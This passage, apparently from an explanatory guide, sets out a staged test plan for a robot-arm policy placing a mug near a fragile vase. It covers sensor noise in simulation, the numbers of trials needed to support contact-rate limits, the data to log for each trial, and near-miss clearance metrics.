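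The simulation should include imperfect sensors. GS and colleagues tested a policy that failed in 2.9% of episodes with perfect readings and in 39% with moderate sensor noise. The filter stays off in this stage to show what the finetuned policy has learned.

The second stage allows one contact because a stricter rule would reject too many good policies. An arm that touches the vase once in 1,000 trials has a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a contact, but a 92% chance of completing 473 with at most one. The allowed contact does no damage if the vase is a dummy, which should have the same weight and shape as the glass one.

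In the supervised stage, a takeover near the vase counts against the policy because it may have prevented a contact. If each trial takes 30 seconds, including the reset, the two physical stages before wider use take about six and a half hours.

If the policy fails a stage, the engineers should find and fix the cause, then start again from simulation with new scenes. They should also record the failed attempt, since repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. For example, planning for two attempts at the supervised stage would require 368 clean trials in each attempt instead of 299.

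Testing for wider use takes far longer. Supporting the 0.1% limit requires 2,995 placements with the vase in the path, which means about 15,000 in total if the vase is in the path in one placement out of five. If people check only one recording in ten, chosen at random, the arms need about 150,000 placements. After any contact, all arms should return to the previous policy until the engineers know the cause.

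For every trial, the engineers should log:

- the versions of the policy, safety model and filter, and the positions of the mug and vase
- whether the arm engaged, whether it completed the task, and which rules it broke
- when the first violation happened
- the smallest distance to the vase, the time spent within 2 cm of it, and any contact force
- every filter correction and human takeover, with the distance to the vase at that moment
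- the verdicts of the safety model and of each independent grader, stored separately

The timing of the first violation helps identify its cause. In *MANIGUARD*, the models without finetuning typically broke a rule almost as soon as they touched something, while the finetuned $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ often did so later, while handling the object. Early violations suggest a problem with how the robot approaches the object, and later ones suggest a problem with the grasp or the route.

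Measuring how close a robot comes to obstacles can reveal a problem before anything breaks. *DexDICE* measures the share of time that a robot spends too close to an obstacle, whether or not it collides, and HazardArena similarly records near-harm. If the mug arm's typical clearance shrinks from 6 cm to 3 cm over a month, the engineers should investigate even if it has never touched a vase. They should restart the sequence of trials if they move the camera, change the gripper or finetune the policy again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.
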